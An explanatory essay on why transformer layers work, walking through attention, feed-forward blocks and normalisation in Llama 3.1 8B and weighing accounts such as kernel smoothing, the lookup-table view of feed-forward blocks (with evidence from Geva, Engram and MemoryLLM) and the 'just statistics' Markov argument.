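# Why transformer layers work: kernel smoothing, manifold geometry, conditioning and their rivals

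## What is inside a transformer layer, and what would explain why it works?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and repeatedly updates each one using the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and nearly every large language model today is a transformer or a close relative. A language model of this kind splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector from a learned table. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and then one more matrix turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Training uses gradient descent. A program computes how the prediction error would change if each parameter (each number in the model's matrices) changed slightly, adjusts every parameter slightly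 to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge body of text.

Each transformer layer combines attention, a feed-forward block, normalisation and skip connections. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka (2025) found GPT-2, from 2019, surprisingly similar in structure to the newer DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4. Engineers arrived at this combination largely by trial and error, and researchers still disagree about why it works.

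### The linear algebra

The dot product of two vectors, $u\cdot v=\sum_r u_rv_r$, multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. It is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions, and zero when they are at right angles.

A matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns maps a vector of $n$ numbers to a vector of $m$ numbers. Each output number is the dot product of one row with the input. The rank of $W$ is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. If one matrix maps 4,096 numbers to 128 and a second maps those 128 back to 4,096, their product is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with rank at most 128. The second matrix can't recover any information the first one discarded.

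Every matrix amounts to a rotation (possibly with a reflection), a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation. The stretch factors $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are its singular values, and the rank is the number of nonzero ones. A matrix with singular values 3 and 0.01 has rank 2, but it flattens the plane almost to a line. Researchers often measure this with the stable rank, $\sum_r\sigma_r^2/\sigma_1^2$, which is about 1.00001 here. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, here 300, and it affects how fast gradient descent can make progress.

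### One token's vector on its way through a layer

We use Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, as an example. It has 32 layers and gives each token a vector of 4,096 entries (*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, 2026). We write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$ as it enters a layer.

The layer first normalises $x_i$. Most current models use RMS normalisation, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its $D$ entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g$:

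$$\mathrm{Norm}(x)=g\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac1D\sum_r x_r^2}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The older layer normalisation also subtracts the mean and adds a learned shift (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*). With either method, the next step receives a vector of standard size, however large $x_i$ has grown.

Attention comes next, and it is the only part of the layer in which tokens affect one another. Three learned matrices turn the normalised vector $z_i$ into a query $q_i=W_Qz_i$, a key $k_i=W_Kz_i$ and a value $v_i=W_Vz_i$, each with $d=128$ entries. The names come from databases, where a lookup compares a query with stored keys and returns the value that goes with the matching key. Attention is a soft version of this. It takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key of every token up to and including $i$, divides by $\sqrt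 d$, and turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

The softmax function turns scores into weights. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, attention computes $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt d)\,V$. A mask is also applied to give later tokens zero weight, because a model learning to predict the next token must not have access to it.

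In a small example from the textbook chapter *Queries, Keys, and Values*, three tokens have scores 0, −1 and −2, and values (1, 3), (0, 0) and (4, 1). The softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output is about (1.0, 2.1), a blend of the three values. Multiplying the scores by ten gives the first token 99.995% of the weight, so the output is practically that token's value, (1, 3). The same formula can behave like an average or like a lookup, depending on how far apart the scores are.

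This is also why attention scores are divided by $\sqrt d$. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product is a sum of $d$ terms of variance 1, so its variance is $d$. With $d=128$, raw scores would have a standard deviation of about 11. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one token and its gradient would nearly vanish. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ brings the variance back to 1.

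A layer runs many of these computations side by side, and each one is a head. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer; to save memory, each group of four shares its keys and values. An output matrix $W_O$ maps the 32 results back to a vector of 4,096 entries. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this is the same as giving each head $h$ its own slice of $W_O$ and adding up the results, so that head $h$ contributes

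$$\sum_{j\le i}a^h_{ij}\,W^h_OW^h_V\,z_j$$

The weights $a^h_{ij}$ determine which tokens contribute, while the product $W^h_OW^h_V$ separately determines what they contribute. That product has rank at most 128, so one head can pass on at most 128 dimensions of a token's vector. The scores are similarly limited. Up to scaling, the score is $z_i^TW_Q^TW_Kz_j$, and the matrix $W_Q^TW_K$ also has rank at most 128. This formula omits a position-dependent rotation that Llama applies to queries and keys so that word order counts.

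The layer adds the heads' combined output to $x_i$, the vector as it was before normalisation. This addition is a skip connection, and it means that attention only has to compute a change. The sum, $u_i$, goes through a second normalisation and into the feed-forward block, which handles each token separately. In the 2017 design a first matrix widened the vector from 512 entries to 2,048, a simple function set the negative entries to zero, and a second matrix brought the vector back to 512. Without the zeroing, the two matrices would collapse into one. Llama uses a gated version,

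$$\mathrm{FF}(z)=W_D\big(\phi(W_Gz)\odot W_Uz\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a smooth relative of the zeroing function and $\phi(W_Gz)$ is the gate, which scales the other factor up or down. The hidden layer here has 14,336 entries. The three matrices hold about 176 million parameters, against 42 million for attention, so some four fifths of the layer's parameters sit in the part that never compares tokens. A second skip connection completes the layer:

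$$u_i=x_i+\mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_1),\dots,\mathrm{Norm}(x_i)\big),\qquad x_i'=u_i+\mathrm{FF}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(u_i)\big)$$

Each block only adds its output to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far.

Transformer designs vary. The 2017 transformer normalised after each addition. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises each block's output just before adding it, and also normalises queries and keys to keep the attention scores from growing too large, as *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) explains. Other changes affect attention itself. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrid designs as mainstream. In OLMo 3, three in every four layers restrict attention to a window of nearby tokens. The same share of Qwen3.5's layers use Gated DeltaNet,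 which keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of stored keys and values, so an explanation that depends on softmax attention covers at most a quarter of that model's layers.

### What "why does it work?" is asking

"Why it works" covers at least three questions: what a trained layer computes, why gradient descent can find parameters that compute it, and why the trained model does well on text it has not seen. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as apparent that deep networks can represent rich enough functions, but says it is much less clear how training picks a good function out of so many, or why such simple gradient methods suffice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) similarly separates approximation, optimisation and generalisation, and warns that a theorem about one may rest on assumptions that leave out the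 others.

Whether suitable parameters exist, whether gradient descent finds them and whether the trained model generalises are separate questions. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 262,144 keys, each with a random value out of 512 possible ones. It learned every pair, but there was nothing to generalise, because the known pairs carry no information about a new one. Dong and colleagues also proved that a single layer can approximate any continuous function of a bounded sequence in which later tokens do not affect earlier outputs, even if its query and key matrices keep their random starting values. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not whether gradient descent would find them or how wide the layer would have to be.

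There are five accounts of why the layer works, and two views on which there is less to explain than it seems. They differ on these questions as follows.

| Account | Claim | Question it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing and regularisation | Attention averages over similar tokens, which damps noise and favours smooth functions | What a layer computes; to some extent, success on unseen text |
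| Low-dimensional projection and manifold geometry | Layers keep a few useful directions of long vectors and arrange what the model has learned on curves and surfaces | What a layer computes |
| Multiplicative feature interactions | Multiplying two quantities that depend on the input yields functions that are costly to build by adding | What a layer computes |
| Overparameterisation | Surplus parameters make good solutions easy to reach, and training tends towards simple ones | Why training works; success on unseen text |
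| Matrix conditioning | Normalisation, skip connections and similar choices keep singular values within a moderate range, so that gradient descent does not stall | Why training works |
| Lookup-table view | A layer stores entries and returns the one that matches its input | What a layer computes |
| Statistical view | A language model only reproduces the frequencies of word sequences in its training text | Success on unseen text, by denying that it goes far beyond those frequencies |

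Accounts with different entries in the last column can both be true. For example, conditioning could explain training while smoothing explains attention. The lookup-table view and the smoothing account conflict, at least where they describe the same block, because returning one stored entry is a different computation from averaging many.

### Identities, fits and experiments

An algebraic identity shows that a layer's formula equals some other formula. For instance, attention's weighted average has the form of a kernel smoother, an older statistical tool. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) suggests that this makes the transformer's "magic" look less mysterious. The identity may clarify what is inside a layer, but it cannot explain why a trained model works better than an untrained one, because it holds exactly for both. Before training,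 when all of Llama's matrices contain random numbers, every head already computes a softmax-weighted average, yet the model produces gibberish. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives the extreme case of a circuit inside a network, which is always a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, though this is "not very useful".

A good fit is a simple description that matches a model's numbers or behaviour. It is more informative than an identity because it could have turned out false, but it needs a baseline. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic scores for verbal explanations of a model's internal features can look meaningful even when the model's weights are random. A fit can also be accurate and still mislead. *Q-First* (2026) measured the query matrices of a released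 model with vectors of 1,024 entries and found a stable rank of about 48, against 351 at random initialisation. But the small singular values also mattered, so the model needs more than 48 dimensions. Cutting the query and key matrices to rank 48 raised the model's loss by 1.92 bits per byte of text, where uniform guessing gives a loss of 8. Even cutting them to rank 512 raised it by 0.15.

That cut is an example of the remaining kind of evidence, an experiment that changes a component and measures the effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that if removing a head makes a model worse, the head was contributing. A correlation between the head's weights and the output would not establish that. In an experiment that bears directly on the kernel identity, Dong and colleagues trained a standard transformer and a variant whose query and key matrices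 stayed frozen at their random starting values. Attention is a softmax-weighted average in both. On Wikipedia text, the standard model reached a log perplexity (average surprise per token, so lower is better) of 2.78 and the frozen one 3.07. On a task of retrieving the value that had followed a given key earlier in the sequence, they scored 100% and 97%. The results differed only slightly under the same formula, because the parts that could still learn made up for most of the loss. Another variant, which mixed tokens with the same fixed random matrix for every input, scored only 3.73 on the text and 11% on retrieval. The kernel identity does not hold for that variant, because its weights don't come from comparing tokens. For retrieval, then, having weights that depend on the input mattered far more than having learned queries and keys.

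Experiments of this sort can mislead. Freezing a component from the start shows what training can achieve without it, which may differ from what the component does in a normally trained model. Removing it from a finished model gets closer to that, but the later layers then receive vectors unlike any that occur in ordinary use. An intervention may also change the output through a different mechanism from the one being tested. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites work in which editing one part of a model's internal vectors changed the output through a dormant parallel pathway. Many published comparisons also change two things at once. OLMo 2's training curves were steadier after its designers moved the normalisation, but Raschka notes that the same curves include the new normalisation of queries and keys, so it is hard to tell how much the move contributed by itself.

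## Is a feed-forward block a lookup table?

The lookup-table view has its best case in the feed-forward block, which holds most of a layer's parameters. On this view the block stores facts and phrases, and the vector it receives works like a search term. The algebra invites the comparison. The 2017 form of the block, without constant terms, is a sum over its $m$ hidden units:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

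Here $k_i$ is row $i$ of the first matrix, $v_i$ is column $i$ of the second, and $\phi$ turns negative numbers into zero. Each hidden unit supplies one entry, with $k_i$ as its key and $v_i$ as its value. The block takes the dot product of $x$ with every key, applies $\phi$, and adds up the values weighted by the results. Llama's gated version is also a weighted sum of values, but each entry has two keys, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and its weight is the product $\psi(x\cdot g_i)(x\cdot u_i)$. The function $\psi$ is smooth and similar to $\phi$, but it doesn't cut off negative numbers completely, and the weight can be negative. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 entries across all its layers. Attention also has keys and values, but it computes them from each text, whereas the feed-forward block's keys and values are fixed after training.

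Two hidden units can produce both a table lookup and a blend. Let the keys be $k_1=(1,0)$ and $k_2=(0,1)$, and the values be $v_1=(3,0,2)$ and $v_2=(0,3,2)$, whose entries are scores for three possible next words, "tea", "coffee" and "water".

| Input | Weights | Output | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 and 0 | (3, 0, 2) | tea |
| (−1, 1) | 0 and 1 | (0, 3, 2) | coffee |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | (3, 3, 4) | water |
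| (−1, −1) | 0 and 0 | (0, 0, 0) | none |

For the first two inputs, the block acts as a table because one key matches and its value comes out unchanged. For (1, 1), both keys match, the values add, and the top output is "water", which neither entry ranks first. So a block behaves as a table if, for nearly every input it receives in practice, one weight is much larger than all the others. Whether this holds depends on the trained parameters, so we can't tell from the formula alone.

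### What the entries of a trained block contain

Vaswani and colleagues had already noticed the key-value reading of the feed-forward block, as *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) points out. In 2019, Sukhbaatar and colleagues built a transformer that folds the feed-forward block into attention as a fixed set of learned keys and values. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) applied the reading to trained models, conjecturing that each key detects a pattern in the text so far and that its value stores a prediction of what comes next.

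They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, with 4,096 entries per layer. They drew ten keys at random from each layer and, for each key, found the 25 training passages that gave it the largest weights. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. These patterns covered 65% to 80% of the passages. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were superficial; one first-layer key responded to passages ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, patterns based on topic became more common, and a key in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

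The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the model's output matrix to see which next token it favoured, then checked whether that token followed the key's top passage. It almost never did in layers 1 to 10, but agreement rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. Random guessing from a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would agree 0.0004% of the time, so the link is real, but the great majority of entries lack it. Checking a single passage is a harsh test, though, and of the 100 values with the most confident predictions, 46 agreed with at least one of their key's top 50 passages.

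The same paper contains some of the best evidence against a literal table. On 4,000 passages from outside the training text, between 10% and 50% of a block's entries were typically active, which means hundreds at once. In every layer, the block's top token matched none of its entries' top tokens for at least 68% of the passages, as in the "water" example above. When an entry's top token did match the block's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time, and Geva and colleagues suggested that single entries may cache very common patterns. The skip connection then adds the block's output to the incoming vector. When this changed the model's top token, the new one was usually a compromise that was the top token of neither.

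Later work on newer models supports the idea that the block blends entries, but gives less support to treating them individually. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) kept only the ten entries with the largest weights. Those ten accounted for 24% of the variance in the block's output in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and 16% in Gemma 2 2B. Correcting for the different lengths of the values made no difference. Ten entries therefore leave most of the variance unexplained, whereas an ordinary lookup table would need only one entry to give its output.

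Ye and colleagues also asked how many entries have a recognisable meaning. They compared the entries with the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features, in the hope that each feature means one thing. The two scored similarly on automatic benchmarks. But when one author inspected 50 entries and 50 autoencoder features from Gemma by hand, without knowing which were which, 36 of the entries and 35 of the features showed no clear pattern. The automatic scores are also less impressive next to a random baseline. One benchmark measures how well a language model can describe an entry or feature in words and then predict from the description which new texts will activate it. In Llama, the trained entries scored 0.75, the autoencoder 0.82, and a block with random weights 0.66.

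This is hard to reconcile with Geva and colleagues' finding of a pattern for every key, but they used a looser standard. They counted a pattern if it appeared in at least three of the 25 training passages that activated the key most strongly. An entry can have a clear theme in the passages that activate it most, even if most of its contributions are small and occur in unrelated texts.

### How much a matrix can hold

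The arithmetic of associative memory gives a reason to expect overlapping entries. An associative memory stores facts as separate pairs in a weight matrix. To store a key $k$ with a value $v$, one adds the matrix $vk^T$, which turns any input $x$ into $(k\cdot x)\,v$. After $N$ pairs have gone in, presenting the key $k_j$ returns

$$\Big(\sum_{i}v_ik_i^T\Big)k_j=(k_j\cdot k_j)\,v_j+\sum_{i\neq j}(k_i\cdot k_j)\,v_i$$

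The first term is the wanted value and the second is noise from all the other pairs. If the keys are at right angles to each other, the noise vanishes. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a matrix, constructed by Bietti and colleagues, that stores a complete table of word pairs this way. Given one token's vector, the matrix returns the log-probability of every possible next token. This works because the token vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. The construction shows what one matrix can store, but training may store something else there.

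A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles, so a memory with more than $d$ key-value pairs has to tolerate noise. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that with $N$ random pairs, the squared length of the noise is about $N/d$ times that of the wanted value. Setting negative matches to zero, as the 2017 block does, halves this ratio to $N/(2d)$. For a block of that kind with Llama's dimensions, 14,336 entries for vectors of 4,096 numbers, the ratio would be 1.75, so the other entries together would outweigh the right one even if the input were an exact copy of its key. Trained keys aren't random, so this is only a baseline, but it suggests that clean retrieval would have to come from training.

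Training may not favour clean retrieval. Zhong and colleagues hypothesise that imprecise recall is useful because it lets unrelated facts share the same entries, so a block of fixed width can store more of them. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic gave its models' feed-forward blocks a sharper activation function. The hidden units became easier to interpret, but accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. This fits the hypothesis, although the new activation function may have changed other things too.

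Total capacity behaves roughly as one would expect of a store. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, reports that the number of facts a model can memorise grows in proportion to its size and levels off as training repeats them. But the work it cites also found that error on unseen facts falls as the number of training facts rises. Independent entries would not help with a fact that was never stored, so relations between facts must partly explain this improvement. One proposal, geometric memory, is that the relative positions of learned vectors encode those relations.

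### Rewriting a fact

If a block stores facts as entries, we should be able to find an entry and change it. Dai and colleagues proposed that particular hidden units, which they called knowledge neurons, express particular facts. Meng and colleagues traced factual recall to the feed-forward blocks of certain layers, and their editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, change a model's answer without retraining (recounted in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

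ROME is short for rank-one model editing, and the simplest change of this type takes one line. Let $c$ be the list of weights that a block's entries receive when the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, and let $V$ be the block's second matrix, so that the output is $Vc$. To get a new output $v^*$, replace $V$ with

$$V+\frac{(v^*-Vc)\,c^T}{c\cdot c}$$

Multiplying the edited matrix by $c$ gives exactly $v^*$. For any other input, with weights $c'$, the output shifts by $(v^*-Vc)$ times $(c\cdot c')/(c\cdot c)$. In a block that zeroes negative matches, no weight is negative, so the shift is zero only if the two inputs have no active entry in common. With hundreds of entries active at once, two inputs will almost always share at least one, so a simple edit also slightly changes the outputs on other topics.

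Successful edits are good evidence that feed-forward blocks can influence factual answers, but weaker evidence that the facts were stored in a table beforehand. The formula above works for any matrix $V$, including a random one that stores nothing, so we learn little about how training stored a fact from being able to write one into a block. The formula also rewrites a pattern across many entries rather than a single row of a table.

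Two results in Jia and colleagues' survey further complicate the lookup-table view. Qiu and colleagues found that changing keys generally edits a model more effectively than changing values. This fits poorly with a literal table, where one would correct a fact by overwriting its value. In a 2023 experiment, Geva and other coauthors blocked individual components while a model recalled facts. They found that early feed-forward blocks mainly added information about the subject to its vector, and attention in later layers then extracted the requested attribute. Retrieving a single fact can therefore require several layers and both kinds of block.

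### Feed-forward blocks rebuilt as tables

A more direct test is to replace the blocks with real tables and see what the model loses. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues at Apple (2026) did this in *MemoryLLM*. Each feed-forward block receives only the token's original vector from the input table, without the context that attention adds. The block can therefore produce only one output for each token in the vocabulary. After training, an engineer can compute and store all 128,256 outputs for each layer, then discard the block.

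Jaiswal and colleagues trained the models on 50 billion tokens and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token under a model's predictions. With 737 million parameters in total, a conventional transformer reached 19.7 on web text and MemoryLLM reached 22.1. A conventional model with only 265 million parameters, slightly more than MemoryLLM has outside its tables, reached 23.2. The tables therefore provided about a third of the improvement that the additional parameters provide in ordinary blocks. The rest required blocks that receive the context. In a mixed design, they gave three eighths of the feed-forward parameters back to a part that receives the contextual vector, which nearly closed the gap at the one-billion-parameter scale.

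They also scaled down the tables' output in a finished model and concluded that recall suffers more than reasoning. At half strength, the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell by 39%, while the score on Winogrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, fell by 4%. That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the intact model got only 52% on Winogrande, where each question has two options, so its score was already close to chance.

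### Engram: a table beside the blocks

The most informative test so far came in January 2026, when Cheng and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced Engram, a lookup table that works alongside the feed-forward blocks. They built it because transformers seem to be bad at looking things up. They reproduce an example in which a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first layers, the vector for "Wales" represents a country in the United Kingdom. Around layer 4 it represents a royal title, and only in layer 6 does it represent Diana. The model uses six layers of attention and feed-forward computation to recognise a fixed phrase that a table could look up in one step.

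Engram's table has rows for n-grams, here sequences of two or three tokens. There are too many possible sequences to give each its own row, so a hash function (a fixed formula that scrambles its input) turns the last few tokens into a row number. Different sequences sometimes get the same row. To reduce the effect of these collisions, Engram uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table, and joins the retrieved rows into one vector $e_t$. Before hashing, Engram merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which shrinks the vocabulary by 23%.

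So far this is a lookup in the strict sense. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, and a computer can work them out before the model runs. But the same phrase can mean different things, and a row may belong to the wrong phrase, so the design adds a gate that depends on context:

$$\alpha_t=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{Norm}(h_t)\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(W_Ke_t)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is the token's current vector, which already includes context from attention, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The layer multiplies the retrieved content $W_Ve_t$ by $\alpha_t$, applies a small filter over neighbouring positions, and adds the result through a skip connection. If the row doesn't fit the context, $\alpha_t$ is close to zero and the row has little effect. In the trained model, the gate tended to open at the end of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "by the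 way". Removing the gate was among the changes that raised the loss most.

Cheng and colleagues then compared the table with ordinary feed-forward parameters. Their baseline was a mixture of experts, in which a router picks a few of many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, for each token. Most parameters are therefore inactive for any given token, as they are in a table, where each token needs only a few rows. The team moved inactive parameters from the experts to the table while holding total parameters, active parameters and training compute fixed.

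The loss followed a U-shaped curve as the table's share of the inactive parameters grew. In models with about 10 billion parameters, it was 1.7248 with experts alone and 1.7109 with roughly a fifth of the inactive parameters in the table. The best share was 20% to 25% at both sizes tested. At about 60% the table no longer helped, and beyond that it raised the loss. The improvement of 0.0139 is small, about 1.4% in perplexity, but it required no additional parameters or computation. In a separate experiment with the experts unchanged, the loss kept falling as the table grew to 10 million rows. So the loss rises when the table takes too many parameters from the experts, not simply because the table is large.

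A larger-scale comparison used two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, both trained on 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts per layer to choose from, and the other had 55 experts plus a table of 5.7 billion parameters.

| Test | Experts only | With table | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (hard reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 58.0 | 62.7 | 4.7 |
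| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

Cheng and colleagues stress that reasoning gained more than knowledge, but this does not hold for every test. CMMLU, a Chinese exam they class as knowledge-intensive, gained 4.0 points, more than ARC-Challenge, which they class as reasoning. (Their abstract puts the MMLU gain at 3.4, but that is the figure for MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the test.) The plainest tests of factual recall gained little, though they should have gained most if the table's main benefit were room for more facts.

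Their explanation is that with the table, the early layers don't have to assemble phrases, which leaves more layers for other computation. In support of this, the vectors in layer 5 of the Engram model resemble those in about layer 12 of the baseline. Also, in a smaller model, a single table worked best in layer 2 and became less useful the deeper they placed it, as one would expect if it replaces work done in the early layers.

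The table does hold facts, though. Switching it off in the finished model cut scores on factual tests to between 29% and 44% of their previous level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93% of theirs. This shows that a model trained with a table comes to depend on it, but not that ordinary feed-forward blocks store facts in the same form. The later layers had also never been trained without the table's output.

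DeepSeek has since used the design in a large released model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's September report on the model, lists 196 billion Engram parameters in addition to a backbone of 552 billion. They are in two modules, near the start and about a third of the way up a stack of 40 layers, and cover sequences of two to four tokens. Each module has 24 tables of about 16 million rows. The Engram parameters make up about 27% of the parameters that are inactive for a given token, close to the share that did best in the January experiments. The engineers kept the gate but dropped the small filter because they judged its benefit too slight to justify the added complexity. The model differs from its predecessor in many other ways, so we can't tell from its scores how much the tables contributed, but DeepSeek worries about serving costs and evidently thought they were worth including.

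A table can take over some of a layer's work, and the model improves when it does. This is a mixed result for the lookup-table view. The benefit from adding a separate table suggests that the experts were not already efficient tables. They also seem to do more than store short phrases, because the loss began to rise as the table replaced more of their capacity. Every model in the comparison kept its attention and its active experts, so the table replaced only part of the spare capacity.

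### Is a soft table still a table?

Defenders of the lookup view have a good answer to most of these objections. *Locas* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the feed-forward block as a "soft look-up table". Many slots in a memory can respond at once, and a slot need not have a meaning a person could name. Facts can be spread across many entries and retrieved by partial match. On this reading, MemoryLLM did worse because it searched with a single token stripped of context, and Engram's table reached the limit of its usefulness because two or three tokens describe a context poorly. A real feed-forward block searches with a vector that summarises the whole text so far. Zhong and colleagues' capacity argument also gives a reason for the lookup to be soft.

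Reading the block as a lookup table has practical uses too. Lu and colleagues add new entries to a model while it reads a long text, to store what no longer fits in its context window. In the simpler version, the new key is the block's current input vector, and the new value points in the direction that would make the next token more likely. For gated models like Llama, they copy the keys of the most active existing entries, start the values at zero and train them as the model reads. On whole books, this performed about as well as an established method of adapting a model during use, with a fraction of the added parameters.

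The reply is right that softness alone doesn't refute the view. But if any weighted sum of values counts as a table, then a block of random numbers is one too, and we learn nothing about trained models from the claim. Versions of the claim that could be false have done poorly when tested. Ten entries don't come close to reproducing a block's output, and most of the single entries that Ye and colleagues inspected had no clear meaning. There is still good evidence that feed-forward weights store associations, spread over many units, and that similar inputs retrieve similar things.

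Unlike a lookup table, a soft memory can answer a query that matches none of its entries exactly. It adds up the entries that partly match, and the sum can favour a token that no single entry favours, as it did for more than two thirds of the passages in Geva and colleagues' model. The sum isn't automatically a sensible answer, since a random block would also produce new combinations. Training has to arrange the entries so that their sums are sensible, and calling the block a table doesn't explain how that happens.

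## Are a language model's predictions just statistics of its training text?

The phrase "just statistics" covers two claims, one much weaker than the other. The weak claim is that a language model is a probability distribution fitted to text. This is true of any model trained only to predict the next token, because it outputs a list of probabilities and training makes the actual text more probable. (Companies usually train chat models further on ratings and rewards, so text alone doesn't determine those models' predictions.) The strong claim is that training only arranges the model's parameters to reproduce the frequencies of word sequences in the text. The model would predict "slept" after "the tired dog" because "slept" often followed those words, or some of them, in the training text. If so, a layer would only have to store and retrieve counts, and the other accounts would have little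 left to explain.

The phrase "stochastic parrot", now shorthand for the strong claim, comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The paper describes a language model as stitching together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, with no access to meaning. Most of the paper warns about energy use, datasets too large to document, the prejudices in those datasets, and readers' habit of finding a mind behind fluent text. Those warnings don't depend on the strong claim, and the paper didn't test how well counts of word sequences explain a model's predictions. Its point about meaning is partly philosophical, and n-gram counts can't settle it.

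### The Markov argument

An n-gram model is the strong claim in its purest form. It estimates the probability of a word by dividing two counts:

$$P(\text{slept}\mid\text{tired dog})=\frac{\#(\text{tired dog slept})}{\#(\text{tired dog})}$$

This makes it a Markov model of finite order, whose probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last $k$ symbols. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in the online notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023) that a language model with a fixed context length is one too, because nothing before the start of its context can affect its output. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues formalized this in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024), treating each whole context as a state of the chain. Generating a token adds it to the end of the context and, once the window is full, deletes the oldest token.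 They also proved that the chain has a unique long-run distribution, so the effect of the prompt disappears if the model generates text for long enough.

The proof applies to every model with a fixed context, whatever its architecture and even if its weights are random. It shows that a big enough table of probabilities would behave exactly like the model, but not that anyone could fill in the table by counting. Zekri and colleagues put the number of nonzero entries in GPT-3's table at about $10^{9632}$, while its training text has $5\times10^{11}$ tokens. Even contexts of just three tokens are too numerous to count this way, because GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows $1.3\times10^{14}$ of them, about 250 times the number of tokens in its training text. Most of those contexts are gibberish, but most long passages that people write are also missing from the training text.

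So the network must somehow fill in rows for contexts that never occurred. Shalizi describes this as a complicated, implicit smoothing across contexts. Researchers had tried Markov models of language for decades, with variable context lengths and many kinds of smoothing, and as far as Shalizi knows, none came anywhere close to what large language models can do. The network is a Markov model, but that doesn't explain how it fills in the missing rows so well.

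Shalizi does see a limitation in a fixed context, and illustrates it with the "even process", which has two states. In state A it flips a coin, and either writes 0 and stays in A, or writes 1 and moves to B. In state B it always writes 1 and returns to A. Ones therefore come in blocks of even length, so 0110 can occur but 010 can't. Predicting the next symbol requires remembering only whether the number of ones since the last 0 is even or odd. But if a predictor has only the last $k$ symbols and they are all ones, then however large $k$ is, they don't show where the block began, so the predictor can't determine whether the next symbol is a coin flip or a certain 1. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* notes that the process has finitely many states but is not equivalent to a Markov chain of any finite order.

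The limitation reduces accuracy only slightly, because a window of 20 symbols consists entirely of ones at about one in a thousand positions ($2^{-10}$), and adding two symbols to the window halves that rate. The larger drawback is the storage and data the table requires. With 20 symbols of context, it needs 28,656 rows, one for each string the process can produce, while the two-state description needs one bit of memory.

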